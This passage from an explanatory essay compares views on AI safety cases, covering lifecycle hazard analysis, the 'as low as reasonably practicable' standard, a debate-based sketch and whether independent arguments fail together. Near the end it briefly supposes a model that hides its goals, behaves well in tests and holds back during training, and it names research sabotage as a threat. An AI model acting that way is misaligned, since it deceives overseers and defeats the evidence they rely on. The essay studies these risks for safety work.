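Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to the record of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but this justification fails if they leave out the practices behind that record.

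In their view, the main thing missing is attention to a system's whole life. Many AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions during its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system.

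They also want developers to identify hazards systematically, record what they did about each one and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. UK regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Buhl and colleagues instead ask whether a given error rate could lead to an unacceptable outcome. If running five debates on each research paper met that standard and five more would cost almost nothing, a safety engineer would still expect the developer to run ten.

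Part of this criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most others, because its main evidence concerns how the developer trains the system, and training continues during deployment. But the sketch starts from a model that has already had its initial training, works through only one of its three threats (research sabotage), and barely covers who would accept the remaining risk. A sketch for amplification or recursive reward modelling could have the same omissions, so the objection doesn't favour another scheme.

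The two groups also use safety cases for different purposes. Buhl and colleagues wanted to identify missing research, and their sketch helped shape the institute's agenda. Feakins and colleagues describe the standard for a system that people will use. A sketch can be useful for research long before it meets that standard, provided nobody mistakes it for approval to deploy.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss a more sceptical view from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks throughout development. They share the worry about "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

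### Should a proof be at the centre?

UK AISI's 2024 plan lists, among the field's wide disagreements, whether a safety case should rest mainly on a proof about ideal training. Some advocates think asymptotic or formal proofs are necessary to make AI safe enough, but most leading developers weren't using them at the time, and it was unclear whether they would work for the most advanced models.

The objection to centring a safety case on a proof is that the theorem describes players at or near their best strategies, while developers deploy a particular model. Exploration guarantees are supposed to connect the two, but they are missing. Tests and control measures at least apply to the system the developer has. UK AISI defends asymptotic guarantees as a middle way between testing and full proof, and expects them to be only one part of a safety case.

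Buhl and colleagues likewise suggest combining their argument with others. A developer could test the model in situations designed to elicit misbehavior, train models to have known flaws and check whether the safety methods detect those flaws, or study the model's internal workings. They think independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each has weaknesses.

How much this helps depends on whether the arguments fail independently. Suppose a developer has three arguments, each with a 20% chance of being unsound. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.8%. But if half of each argument's risk comes from a single cause that would undermine all three, that chance rises to just over 10%.

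The test results and the proof seem likely to share causes of failure. A model that hides its goals could behave well in tests and hold back during training, which would undermine both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment methods in general fail independently or together. AISI lists independence of evidence as an open research problem, partly because human judges tend to share biases.

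Studying the model's internal workings might provide more independent evidence. However, Buhl and colleagues expect exploration guarantees to need new techniques for studying those workings too. If a developer used the same technique to support the debate argument and to check separately for hidden goals, a flaw in it could invalidate both.
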